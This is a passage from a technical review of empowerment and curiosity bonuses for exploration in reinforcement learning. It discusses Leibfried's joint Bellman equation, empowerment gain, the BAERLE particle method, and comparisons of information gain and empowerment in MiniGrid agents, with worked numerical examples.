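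In a separate pick-and-place task, the Fetch had to move a box to a goal and received a reward of 1 when the box was within 5 centimetres of it. Half the goals were on the table and half in the air, so a robot that could only push would succeed about half the time. The baseline was Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), which learns from failed attempts by treating the place where the box ended up as the goal. HER learned faster at first, but its average success rate stayed at about 0.5, and none of its ten runs reached 0.6. With the combined bonus, three of ten runs learned to lift the box to the goal, which HER never did, and reached a success rate of about 1. The other seven did not learn to do this, so the method was far from reliable.

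The pick-and-place comparison did not include ICM, so only the lifting tasks show what empowerment adds to novelty. Even there, empowerment may not explain the result, because the combined bonus also removes the novelty reward once the robot is touching the object. A robot that is no longer rewarded for unpredictable collisions might handle objects more gently even without empowerment. Dai and colleagues don't report a robot that switched from novelty to no bonus at the same point, which would have separated the two effects. They also don't report empowerment without novelty, which would have shown how much the initial novelty phase matters.

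Dai and colleagues' attempt to reuse old data provides more direct evidence about model error. Many algorithms store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. A stored task reward stays valid, but an empowerment estimate from early in training is unreliable because the network that produced it had learned very little. They therefore recalculated the bonus with the latest network each time the algorithm drew a stored transition. This version learned to lift the sphere from much less experience than the version that used only fresh data.

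They also combined the bonus with Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), a method that trains a set of distinguishable skills. With DIAYN alone, the five skills were different arm movements that never touched the box. With the empowerment bonus added, the robot learned to push the box in several directions and to lift it. These examples come from a single task and have no success rates, but they are consistent with the bonus's purpose. Because it counts only the object's state, it leads DIAYN to learn skills that differ in how they affect the object.

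### Reward and empowerment in one equation

In the other experiments with a task reward, the designer calculated a bonus and added it to that reward. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, built both into the definition of a state's value. A Bellman equation defines this value through the values of the states that can follow. Theirs is

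V(s) = max over π and q of the average of [ αr + β( log q(a | s′, s) − log π(a | s) ) + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the task reward, α and β are weights, and γ is the discount factor. The middle part is the variational estimate of one-step empowerment, where π is the policy and q is the inverse model. Setting β to zero gives the ordinary Bellman equation, and the agent only accumulates empowerment if α is zero.

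The equation is harder to solve than the ordinary one because the best inverse model and the best policy depend on each other. Leibfried and colleagues update each in turn until both stop changing, much as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and then update the values. They prove that this process converges to a single set of values. Adding up one-step empowerment over time also avoids the exponential growth in the number of action sequences. On a 16 by 16 grid, the accumulated values were high where the agent could reach many cells and low near corners and dead ends, similar to a map of multi-step empowerment.

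That proof assumes known transition probabilities. For simulated robots, Leibfried and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that learns the dynamics. They needed the network because stored transitions came from old policies, but the equation depends on what the current policy would do. They trained the inverse model on the network's predictions instead of real transitions, so the estimate measures the agent's control in the learned model.

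They also fixed the standard deviation of every prediction from the transition network at 0.00001. The network could therefore express neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty, and its predicted distributions were just as narrow where it had no data. Unlike the lever models that give both colours equal probability, this network cannot lower the score of an unfamiliar state through uncertainty in its predictions. Its errors affect the score only through the outcomes it predicts, which may be too close together or too far apart.

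Leibfried and colleagues tested two agents in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per task. One agent solved the joint equation, and the other learned empowerment separately and used it as a bonus for soft actor-critic (SAC), then among the best algorithms for such tasks. Both agents did better than the baselines early in training on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the joint agent learned faster at first with a four-legged "ant", and the bonus helped SAC with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the joint agent beat two older algorithms on almost every task but did not consistently beat SAC. The bonus also did not always help SAC. Leibfried and colleagues expected this because a task may reward states in which the agent has little control.

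SAC is the most informative baseline because it differs from the joint agent in a single term. Replacing the inverse model q with a uniform distribution gives SAC's objective, which rewards the agent for choosing varied actions whatever their effects. The inverse model adds the requirement that the actions have distinguishable effects. The mixed results against SAC suggest that this requirement helps in some tasks but not in general.

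MuJoCo's walking tasks are a weak test of exploration with sparse rewards because they reward the agent at every step for moving forward, so even a clumsy first attempt gets feedback. The results support using empowerment to help a poor initial policy start improving, which is a different problem from finding a reward that random behaviour almost never reaches.

### How researchers test sparse rewards now

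Researchers still use MiniGrid, but the difficult tasks have become larger. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) uses a version of KeyCorridor with more rooms, a ten-by-ten taxi task that the agent sees as images, and Montezuma's Revenge. In the first two, the agent gets no reward until it completes the whole task. By this standard, the version of KeyCorridor that Massari and colleagues' baseline solved in 250,000 frames would barely test exploration. In 2026, Garg and colleagues also tested an empowerment bonus on goal-reaching tasks with simulated ants and a robot arm.

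Researchers have also become more careful about how they define the reward. MiniGrid's default reward is 1 − 0.9t/T, where t is the number of steps taken and T is the limit. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that this mixes success with speed and isn't strictly sparse. It offers a flat reward of 1 as an alternative and records success separately.

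Later tests on DoorKey, at the size Massari and colleagues used, show how much results depend on implementation. *RLeXplore* (2024) compares the average reward per episode after one million steps with the results an earlier study reported for the same methods.

| Method | Earlier study | *RLeXplore* |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.0 | 0.22 |
| ICM | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Random Network Distillation (RND) | 0.0 | 0.82 |
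| RE3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The versions without a bonus use different learning algorithms, which accounts for some of the change. ICM and RND are both based on prediction error, and RE3 rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states. ICM went from nearly useless to nearly as good as the best method, although the idea behind it was the same. When results for the same idea differ this much, testing one implementation of an empowerment bonus isn't enough to show whether empowerment works on DoorKey.

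The ranking of methods also varies between studies and input formats. *ARM-FM* (2025) found ICM consistently better than RND on DoorKey tasks, although its code was adapted from *RLeXplore*, which found the two almost equal. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that counting visits to each state worked best when agents saw MiniGrid as a compact table of tiles. DIAYN, the method closest to empowerment in that comparison, struggled on a 16 by 16 DoorKey, as did the agent without a bonus. With images as input, an equivalent of counting did poorly in most tasks. Massari and colleagues used the compact form, so a simple count would have been a strong competitor to both of their bonuses.

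Choosing the weight of the bonus remains a problem. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the usual practice of setting one fixed weight by hand, as Massari and colleagues did for each task. They train a network that sets the weight for each state, raising it where a larger bonus tends to precede a larger task reward. The network needs some task reward to learn from. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, argue that adding a bonus to the task reward makes it hard for the agent to work out which actions led to which reward. They instead use several intrinsic rewards to guide the updates of a policy whose only objective is the task reward.

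*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs an environment where empowerment fails as a drive to explore even when the agent computes it exactly. A machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display keeps responding to the agent's buttons by a rule the agent already knows, but the machine never reveals whether the alarm will ring.

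The agent's empowerment is 1 bit whenever the working display is about to respond, and zero in inspection mode. Every policy that maximises average or discounted empowerment therefore chooses play and never learns about the alarm in advance. Viteri and colleagues prove that this is strictly worse exploration than inspecting. An agent that inspects can simulate everything the playing agent sees, because it knows the display's rule and also hears the alarm. The playing agent can't work out what inspection would have revealed, because the alarm could still ring after any length of silence. Bonuses based on counts and prediction error fail in the same environment, so the result doesn't favour them over empowerment.

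## Rewarding a better estimate of one's own control (2021 and 2025)

In Viteri and colleagues' machine, an agent that maximises empowerment chooses play because it already has control there. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding an agent for improving its estimate of its empowerment, rather than for being in a state where the estimate is high. The agent would get no reward for play, because it already knows how the display responds to its buttons, and none for inspection, because it can't influence the alarm.

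### Learning about control and having it

An agent's estimated empowerment can rise because the agent moved to a better place or because it learned something. Let Ê(s; D) be the estimate for state s from data D, and let D′ be the data after one more transition, from s to s′. The total change then has two parts:

Ê(s′; D′) − Ê(s; D) = [ Ê(s′; D) − Ê(s; D) ] + [ Ê(s′; D′) − Ê(s′; D) ]

The first bracket is the gain from moving, and the second is the gain from learning. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* notes that reinforcement learning usually treats empowerment as a feature of states, which covers only the gain from moving. It argues that building a better model is by far the more effective way to gain empowerment.

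The second bracket is the simplest reward for empowerment gain. Becker-Ehmck and colleagues use a different criterion, but this one illustrates how rewarding gain differs from giving an ordinary empowerment bonus. Over many updates, the gains for one state add up to the last estimate minus the first, because the estimates in between cancel. With four actions, a one-step horizon and a first estimate of zero, the agent can receive at most 2 bits in total from that state, whereas an ordinary bonus could give it 2 bits on every visit.

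The levers from earlier show how the reward fades. The table uses the cautious model, which starts with one imaginary red and one imaginary green for each lever.

| Pulls of each lever | Gain at working levers (bits) | Average gain at broken levers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Third to tenth | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Eleventh to hundredth | 0.33 | −0.02 |

The working levers give a total reward of 0.92 bits over the first hundred pulls and almost none after that. The broken levers give a small reward at first, when chance differences look like control, and later give negative rewards that cancel it out.

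A better estimate can be a lower one, though. The earlier agent that was unsure whether its levers worked would lose 0.19 bits of reward by correctly learning that they were broken. Rewarding the size of the change, whatever its direction, would fix this, but an agent that mistook noise for control would then earn a reward for the mistake and another for the correction.

### Novelty, surprise and learning progress

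Becker-Ehmck and colleagues describe their framework as combining three signals that researchers usually treat as separate bonuses: novelty, surprise (how improbable an observed outcome was under the model) and learning progress (how much the model improves). *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses surprise and learning progress as alternative rewards, and describes learning progress as closer to Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

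The variational bound from an inverse model shows how all three can come out of one quantity. On fresh transitions, the bound can only be too low on average, so raising it always brings it closer to the truth. Suppose the agent's policy stays the same while training changes its inverse model from q_old to q_new. The bound then rises by

Î_new(s) − Î_old(s) = average of [ −log q_old(a | s, s′) ] − average of [ −log q_new(a | s, s′) ]

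The first average is the agent's surprise, before learning, at which action produced the outcome, and the second is the surprise that remains after learning. The difference between them is learning progress. Novelty affects it indirectly, because the inverse model usually has the most to learn in states the agent hasn't visited.

Surprise before learning therefore raises the reward, and surprise after learning lowers it. This may explain why the 2021 paper lists surprise among the signals it combines, while Becker-Ehmck's doctoral thesis, *Latent State-Space Models for Control* (2022), lists "surprise minimization". *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) offers a related argument for dropping a separate novelty term. It hypothesizes that sustained learning progress already implies novelty, because a model can keep improving only if it keeps receiving information it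 has not yet captured.

This formula measures surprise about the action, whereas ordinary surprise concerns the outcome. The first toss of a coin of unknown bias gives an agent 0.28 bits of information gain but no empowerment gain, because the result carries no information about which action the agent took. The first look at the random 200-pixel screen gives about 56 bits of information gain and, with an ideal estimator, no empowerment gain. Becker-Ehmck calls this a key insight of the approach. A learned model has to simulate only the processes the agent needs to know about to interact with the world.

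### Random regions and traps

Becker-Ehmck and colleagues tested the idea in simple grid worlds. Their agent still had an incentive to explore the whole state space, but it concentrated its exploration where it estimated that it had more influence. It avoided the more random areas and traps that limited its control.

The cap on total gain may explain this. A cell with four reliable exits can yield 2 bits over one step, a cell where one move in five goes astray can yield 1.15, and a cell where every move is random can yield nothing in the long run. A trap that the agent can't leave also yields nothing. But unless the agent's model can generalise from similar places, the agent has to fall into a trap at least once before it can learn to avoid it, and a permanent trap would then end its exploration.

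Grid worlds also make noise easy to recognise, because the agent only has to predict its own position. Suppose an agent with two actions watches the 200 random pixels and keeps separate cautious counts for each action. After one observation per action, about half of the pixels differ between the two actions. Each difference is weak evidence, but together they make the actions look almost perfectly distinguishable, so the agent is rewarded with nearly 1 bit for control it doesn't have. After a hundred observations per action, the estimate is still about half a bit. The agent eventually loses all of this reward, but the early reward could draw it to every new screen.

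*Guiding Exploration Towards Impactful Actions* describes a similar preference in another test, BridgeWalk, where adding estimated empowerment to the reward helped the agent avoid falling into unpredictable water. Because that reward depends on the level of empowerment, the result is stronger evidence for steering exploration towards control in general than for rewarding empowerment gain.

The evidence for empowerment gain is thin. Becker-Ehmck and colleagues presented it as a poster at the *Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* workshop of ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. A year later, the thesis demonstrated its other methods on a real drone and a robot arm but described empowerment gain as being in "a theoretical and conceptual stage".

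Computation is one obstacle to larger tests. According to Garg and colleagues, the method needs a finite set of actions, and the computation required grows exponentially with the horizon. Rewarding improvement requires more still, because the agent needs estimates from both before and after the update. What it learns in one place can also change the estimates elsewhere. On an open grid with five actions and a five-step horizon, discovering that a door opens could change the estimates in 61 cells. An agent that counted every improvement would then have to evaluate almost 400,000 action sequences.

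### A hundred candidate actions

A 2025 proposal by Obst, Weigend and Graf, in *Empowerment Under Uncertainty*, avoids both the finite list of actions and the exponential cost. Their method is called Bayesian Approximate Empowerment for Reinforcement Learning Exploration (BAERLE). It handles continuous actions and looks only one step ahead. The bonus is

b = α × mean + β × variance of the estimated empowerment, if the mean exceeds a threshold δ

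b = 0 otherwise

where α and β are weights. The mean is supposed to reward control and the variance to reward learning. The threshold should keep the agent away from places that it can't predict or control.

The bonus is still mostly a design. Obst and colleagues mention only early experiments on noisy control tasks, where they describe the agent's behaviour as "diverse and structured" but give no scores. They planned comparisons with curiosity methods, but no fuller evaluation seems to have appeared by late 2026. However, the formulas are specific enough to work out what the bonus would do in simple cases.

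To compute it, BAERLE keeps 100 candidate actions, called particles, and moves them with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), a method for arranging points so that they follow a chosen target distribution. For a given state:

1. The learned transition model predicts a distribution over next states for each candidate action. Together, the predictions give the marginal.
2. Each action gets a score, the divergence of its predicted outcomes from the marginal. The score is high if the action does something that the other candidates don't.
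3. The algorithm works out how the score would change if the action changed slightly. This slope is g(a).
4. It moves every action a little, in a direction that depends on the slopes and on where the other actions are.
5. It repeats these steps 50 times and estimates empowerment from the final scores.

The direction in step 4 is

φ(a) = (1/N) Σ [ K(aⱼ, a) · g(aⱼ) + ∇K(aⱼ, a) ], summed over the N particles aⱼ

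K is a kernel, close to 1 for similar actions and close to 0 for very different ones, and ∇K is its slope with respect to aⱼ. *Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (2025) explains that the first term drives particles towards regions where the target distribution is high, and the second pushes them apart so that they stay diverse.

For example, suppose two particles are at 0 and 1, so that K = exp(−distance²) is 0.37 between them. If the score rises to the right with a slope of 1, the directions are 0.32 for the particle at 0 and 1.05 for the one at 1, so both move right and the gap widens. If the score is flat because every action has the same effect, the directions are −0.37 and 0.37, and the particles move apart.

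The full procedure takes 5,000 slope calculations and 500,000 kernel values for each state, so Obst and colleagues run it for only some of the states in each training batch.

### What the spread among actions measures

Obst and colleagues argue that the diversity of the particles "naturally captures epistemic uncertainty". But in the flat case, the particles spread out even if there is nothing left to learn. For example, a robot that has already learned that its motors are dead would still have widely scattered candidate actions, because no action is better than any other.

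Using more particles wouldn't help. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) cites a proof that SVGD reaches its target distribution as the number of particles grows without limit, so in that limit the spread depends only on the target. BAERLE computes its target from a single learned model, so the target doesn't account for other models that also fit the data.

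SVGD can account for uncertainty if its target does. In *Fail2Progress* (2025), which concerns robots that learn from their failures, the particles are also actions, but their target favours actions whose results are hard for the model to predict. This target reflects the model's uncertainty, though it still mixes the epistemic and aleatoric kinds. The particles' spread can also be misleading when actions have many dimensions. *ESCORT* (2025) describes how kernel values then become nearly constant, which prevents the particles from matching the shape of the target.

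The bonus uses the variance of the estimated empowerment, not the spread of the actions. Obst and colleagues don't define this variance further. With only one model, the natural reading is the variance among the particles' scores, which is correctly zero for the dead motors. But when an action distribution achieves the maximum mutual information that defines empowerment, every action with nonzero probability has the same score. If one action scored higher, choosing it more often would raise the mutual information. So if the particles reached the empowerment-maximising distribution, the variance would be zero however much or little the agent knew.

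BAERLE's particles don't generally reach that distribution, because their target makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm also multiplies that exponential by the action's current probability, and omitting this factor changes where the process settles. In the earlier example, where only one of a hundred actions has a different outcome, Blahut–Arimoto gives that action a probability of 0.5. BAERLE's rule settles at 0.09 if it updates the marginal along with the particles. That action then scores 2.39 nats and the others 0.10 each, so the scores have a variance of 0.44 even though the agent knows exactly what every action does.

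The estimate of the mean may be more reliable. Obst and colleagues compute empowerment with a log-partition formula. If the formula is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score, it gives the correct 0.69 nats in the same example, whereas a plain average of the scores gives 0.31.

### A threshold that rejects the switch

Before the first trial of the unlabelled switch, the averaged model predicts the same outcome for both positions. BAERLE's mean and variance are therefore both zero, and the threshold suppresses the bonus. Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty in the variance term wouldn't change this, because the agent never uses that term. Jung and colleagues' rule, by contrast, gives a completely unfamiliar action the maximum score.

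If the agent tries the switch by accident, it gets the bonus only once there is nothing more to learn, and it keeps getting the bonus for as long as it stays.

A neural network may not average the two wirings so neatly. Its random initial weights may make the two positions look slightly different before the agent has tried either, so whether the switch passes the threshold could depend on those weights.

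Lowering the threshold δ rejects fewer useful states but accepts more noise, and the untried switch still fails at any δ above zero. Suppose δ is 0.1 bits and the agent uses the cautious model from the lever example. Working levers score 0.08 bits after one pull of each, which is too low, and 0.19 bits after two pulls of each, which is enough to pass. Broken levers also pass after two pulls of each in one case out of eight. With raw counts instead of the cautious model, broken levers pass half the time after one pull of each.

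The suppression at the switch comes from averaging the models before computing empowerment. The agent could instead keep several possible models, compute its empowerment under each, and take the mean and variance of the results. The table compares the two approaches in bits (the variance is in bits squared).

| Situation | Empowerment of the averaged model | Mean over models | Variance over models | Information gain |
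|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, before any trial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch, after one trial | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Levers, equally likely to be working or broken | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Coin that the agent knows to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mean over models, the untried switch passes the threshold and the coin still fails. The variance now reflects uncertainty about whether the levers work, but not about how the switch is wired, because both wirings would give the agent the same amount of control. Variance in empowerment measures uncertainty about how much control the agent has, not about which action does what.

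Information gain covers both kinds of doubt, but its effect depends on how the agent combines it with empowerment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) tries both adding and multiplying the two. If the agent computes empowerment from the averaged model, multiplying gives the untried switch a value of zero, as BAERLE's threshold does. If the agent adds information gain to the mean empowerment over models, the switch is worth 2 bits before the first trial and 1 bit afterwards, so the agent would prefer an untried switch to an equally useful one it already understands.

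## Curiosity and empowerment compared in agents that learn a world model (2025)

An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment should try an unfamiliar switch but soon stop flipping a fair coin. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu examined how well this works when the agent computes both quantities from a model it is still learning. They compared five rewards: novelty, information gain, empowerment, the sum of information gain and empowerment, and their product. One agent uses a table of states defined by hand, while the other sees only images and learns its own representation of them. Neither gets a task reward while it explores.

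### Floor, ice and lava

The playground is a MiniGrid world with walls, ice and lava. The agent starts in a corner room and has to leave through a narrow gap between walls and lava. A larger area lies beyond the gap, and the agent can reach it by a shortcut across ice or a longer route over reliable floor. Stepping into lava ends the episode.

The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor, these actions always lead to three different combinations of position and direction, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It is the same in a corner as in the middle of a room, because staying put when facing a wall is also a distinct outcome. Ice lowers it, because the agent slips and can't control where it ends up. If a random action replaced the chosen one half the time, empowerment would fall to 0.33 bits. If all three actions had the same distribution of outcomes,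 it would be zero.

### How the table-based agent computes its rewards

The table-based agent knows its position and direction exactly and has to learn only what its actions do. It estimates the transition probabilities from counts:

p(z′ | z, a) = (αN(z, a, z′) + 1) / Σ (αN(z, a, z″) + 1), summed over all states z″

Here z is the current state, N counts how often action a has led from z to z′, and α is 100 times the number of states. (The printed formula omits α from the denominator, but the probabilities add up to 1 only if it is included.) In a grid with 400 states, for example, a single observation raises an outcome's probability from 1/400 to 0.99. One observation therefore affects this model's estimates almost as strongly as it affects those of the raw-count model of the levers.

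Novelty is −log of the share of all visits that went to the current state, so an agent earns 1 bit for visiting a state that accounts for half the visits. This reward never fades completely, because an agent that divides its time evenly among 400 states earns 8.64 bits at every step. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) would class novelty as an entropy reward, since it depends on which states the agent visits and not on how predictable they are, but Mantiuk and colleagues group it with curiosity.

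For information gain, the agent imagines each possible outcome ẑ of an action and works out how far seeing it would shift the prediction:

IG(z, a) = average over ẑ of D( p(z′ | z, a, ẑ) ‖ p(z′ | z, a) )

This measures the expected change in one prediction, so it differs slightly from the expected reduction in uncertainty about the whole model. The agent computes empowerment using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with a one-step horizon.

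The agent plans with its model and always takes the action with the highest predicted long-term reward. In an environment with N states, a reward N/2 steps away still counts for half its value, so the agent plans far ahead even though its empowerment score covers only one step.

### Staying in the corner or dying on the ice

Mantiuk and colleagues ran each table-based agent for 10,000 steps, five times per reward, and plotted discoveries and deaths over time. Information gain produced the most thorough exploration but also frequent deaths, because the agent kept returning to the ice and slipping into lava. The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state and never died. The agent rewarded with the sum of the two explored most of the playground and discovered more states per death. This ratio is a limited measure because it has no finite value for an agent that never dies.

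The empowerment agent stays put partly because of model error. In the 400-state example, a state where the agent has tried no actions scores zero. Trying one action raises the score to about 0.95 bits, because the model now predicts the observed outcome for that action but still predicts that the untried actions could lead anywhere. Once the agent has tried all three actions, the starting state scores 1.57 bits, while states where it has tried nothing still score zero. A perfect model would not help much, because every floor state would score 1.58 bits and the agent would still have no reason to leave.

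The deaths on the ice have a different cause. Suppose an action on the ice leads to one of three cells with equal probability, and the agent has seen each result equally often. The information gain in the 400-state example is then as follows.

| Trials of the action | Information gain on floor (bits) | Information gain on ice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.48 | 8.48 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.096 |
| 30 | 0.00015 | 0.0016 |

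The gain also fades on ice, so the agent isn't drawn there permanently, as it would be in the noisy-television problem. But the agent needs many trials to learn the probabilities on ice, and it acts on even small differences between rewards. After 30 trials of each, the ice is still ten times as rewarding as the floor, and nothing in the reward discourages the agent from going there.

### Adding and multiplying the two rewards

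The sum and the product behave very differently when one term is near zero. The table continues the example, with ice on which all three actions have the same effect. Values are in bits, except the product.

| Situation | Empowerment | Information gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action tried in this state | 0 | 8.48 | 8.48 | 0 |
| One action tried, agent considers another | 0.95 | 8.48 | 9.43 | 8.0 |
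| Floor, 30 trials of each action | 1.58 | 0.00015 | 1.58 | 0.0002 |
| Ice, 30 trials of each action | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0 |

With the sum, the agent is drawn to untried states even though their empowerment score is zero. It receives 1.58 bits for every step on familiar floor, so it loses no reward by crossing floor to reach something new, but it loses nearly 1.58 bits for every step on familiar ice. If the agent treats lava as the end of all reward, dying forfeits about 458 bits of discounted future reward on safe floor. An agent that seeks only information has little to lose by dying once it has gained most of the information available. When nothing is left to learn, the sum reduces to empowerment and the agent can settle down.

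The product filters out the ice but, as with the untried switch, assigns no value to a state where the agent has tried nothing. The agent can still start exploring, because a single trial, made for any reason, raises its empowerment score and makes the remaining actions in that state valuable. Trying "forward" then moves it into the next state. But it has little incentive to seek out a distant region it knows nothing about.

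Each combination can therefore correct a weakness of its parts, because information gain rewards the empowerment agent for leaving its corner and empowerment rewards the information seeker for leaving the ice.

Multiplying exploration bonuses doesn't always help. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) multiplied two other bonuses, one for variety within an episode and one for disagreement among several learned models. The product did worse than the disagreement bonus alone on two of three MiniGrid tasks. They attribute this to the variety term suppressing the useful signal.

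### An agent that learns its own states

A learned world model is a simulator that the agent builds from experience. Mantiuk and colleagues used DreamerV3, whose world model has two main parts. An encoder turns each new image o′ into a latent state z′, a compact code for the agent's situation. A dynamics predictor predicts this code from the previous code and the action, before the agent sees the image. The agent sees only nearby parts of the grid, and nobody tells it which features of the image matter.

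The novelty reward still counts visits, but to latent states instead of positions. The agent also computes empowerment from latent states, giving its three actions equal probabilities instead of searching for the distribution that maximizes empowerment. With so few actions, this lowers the score only slightly. For example, if two of the three actions have the same result, the score is 0.92 bits instead of 1.

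Information gain changes much more. Imagining every possible latent state would take too much computation, so the agent waits for the outcome and compares the encoder's answer with the predictor's:

IG = D( p(z′ | z, a, o′) ‖ p(z′ | z, a) )

Suppose the next image shows the result of a fair coin toss, and the agent has already learned that the coin is fair. The predictor correctly gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. The encoder receives the image and gives the actual result a probability of 1. The reward is 1 bit on every toss, although the agent learns nothing new about the coin.

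The formula measures information about the current situation (how the coin landed) rather than about how the environment works. If the encoder is always certain, the average reward equals the prediction's total uncertainty, both epistemic and aleatoric.

Mantiuk and colleagues observed this mixture in environments with randomly moving walls, where the information-gain agent fixated on the movements and hardly explored. This follows directly from the formula, though they describe it as a gap between theory and practice.

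The choice of formula affects what an agent can learn. Viteri and colleagues prove that a strictly better exploration policy always receives a higher total reward when the reward is undiscounted information gain about a finite set of possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability. Surprise has no such guarantee and fails on their alarm machine.

Agents that learn a world model can avoid the problem. Joseph and colleagues added an ensemble of five predictors to the previous version of Dreamer and rewarded disagreement among them. For a coin flip, this disagreement disappears once all five have learned that the coin is fair. In three larger MiniGrid tasks with a random distractor that the agent's actions influenced, the two methods that relied on disagreement kept succeeding, while ICM, RND and three other baselines, including the product of bonuses, fell to almost no successes. The study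 did not include empowerment.

### Drift that looks like novelty

The Dreamer agent with the novelty reward had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents. Its world model kept changing during training, so a few parts of the latent code changed even when the agent saw nothing new, and the state was then counted as unfamiliar. Mantiuk and colleagues call this "a trivial form of novelty" and blame it for the agent's poor exploration.

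Suppose ten binary parts of the code drift independently while the agent looks at the same wall. That view can then have 1,024 different codes. If all of them are equally frequent, the agent earns 10 bits per step for standing still, more than the 8.64 bits it would earn by visiting 400 stable states equally often.

Unlike the noisy television problem, this can happen in a perfectly still and predictable environment, because the change comes from the agent's own learning. It cannot occur in a table with fixed states, so the table-based experiment could not have revealed it.

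*Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) presents a method for agents that learn from images. It notes that curiosity rewards shift both because the predictive model improves and because the representation beneath it changes. A policy trained on old rewards then has to unlearn its attraction to places that are no longer interesting. The method trains two exploring policies side by side and regularly resets the one with the lower total reward. This helps an agent abandon outdated behavior, but it wouldn't remove false novelty, since a policy that gains reward from drift could have the higher total and avoid being reset.

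### Leaving the starting state but not the room

On the original playground, the Dreamer agents trained for a million steps. The empowerment agent now visited every state in its corner room instead of staying in one place. It still never got through the gap, while agents trained with each of the other rewards did. Adding or multiplying information gain and empowerment again helped, but less clearly than before.

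Mantiuk and colleagues don't explain why the empowerment agent became more mobile. Its scores may have shifted as the network trained, so no single state stayed the best for long. It also had a hundred times as many steps, and Dreamer's policy keeps some randomness, while the table-based agent always takes the action it rates highest.

They then compared four kinds of environment, which were either deterministic or stochastic and either harmless or harmful. Harmful environments contained lava or balls that reduced the agent's reward. In stochastic ones, the positions of walls or balls changed at random. The empowerment agent kept moving in stochastic environments, but in deterministic ones it settled in what they call a "comfort zone", near the start or far from walls and lava.

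We would expect an agent to stay put if its bonus doesn't wear off. Mantiuk and colleagues say that agents prefer open positions because these keep future paths available. But their score looks only one step ahead, and an agent facing a wall still has three distinct outcomes. Agents have reason to avoid lava because it ends the stream of reward, but their preference for keeping away from harmless walls must have another cause, perhaps less certain predictions near obstacles.

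The harmless stochastic environment was the hardest for the information-gain agent. The table shows results from the exploration phase, when reaching the goal did not affect training. The values are based on the assumption that the bars in the published chart follow the order of its legend, which fits the paper's description of the novelty and information-gain agents.

| Reward | Goal reward per step (in hundred-thousandths) | Entropy of observations |
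|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.454 | 0.407 |
| Information gain | 0.106 | 0.659 |
| Empowerment | 2.534 | 0.492 |
| Sum | 0.641 | 0.745 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.756 |

The information-gain agent saw varied images because the walls moved, but it hardly ever reached the goal. The empowerment agent saw less varied images but earned about 24 times as much goal reward. The variety of an agent's observations is therefore a poor measure of exploration in a random environment. The two agents that combined these rewards had the most varied observations, but they earned only about a quarter and a fifth as much goal reward as the agent with empowerment alone.

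### Whether the exploration was useful later

After the exploration phase, the agents moved to new environments with similar properties but different layouts or dynamics, where they received only the task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for deterministic environments, and empowerment prepared them better for stochastic ones. The combinations generally did at least as well as the best single reward.

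Five rewards in four kinds of environment give twenty scores. Fifteen lie between 0.70 and 0.88, and five lie between −0.39 and −0.22. Negative scores require penalties, so the five must come from harmful environments, probably all of the same kind. If so, scores differed by about 1 between that kind of environment and the others, but by less than 0.2 between rewards within any one kind. Mantiuk and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences.

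The advantage of combining rewards may be that the agent is less likely to rely entirely on the wrong one, since curiosity works in half of the environments and empowerment in the other half. This is useful if the designer doesn't know in advance how random the environment will be, even if the combination isn't the best choice in any particular environment.

The weights on the two terms also matter, but the experiment tested only the plain sum and product. With three actions, empowerment can't exceed 1.58 bits, whereas Dreamer's information-gain reward can be much larger when a new image changes many parts of the code. A plain sum could therefore behave almost like information gain alone. The product avoids this problem because rescaling either term doesn't change how it ranks states. The difference in scale might explain why the sum had a weaker effect in the Dreamer agent than in the table-based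 one, but confirming this would require testing several weights.

### How the reward and the model affect each other

The reward determines which data the world model learns from, and the model determines the next reward. The empowerment agent never leaves the corner room, so it continues to underrate the area beyond the gap, as happens with levers that an agent abandons too early. An information-gain agent that watches moving walls fills its training data with movements that no model can predict. With a novelty reward, the network also determines which states count as new.

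A model's predictions outside the familiar area can also be confident but wrong. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, warn that learned world models tend to predict unrealistic events when an agent uses them beyond the situations they can handle. If a model confidently but wrongly predicts three distinct outcomes in an unexplored room, it would give that room high empowerment, which could draw the agent out of the familiar area.

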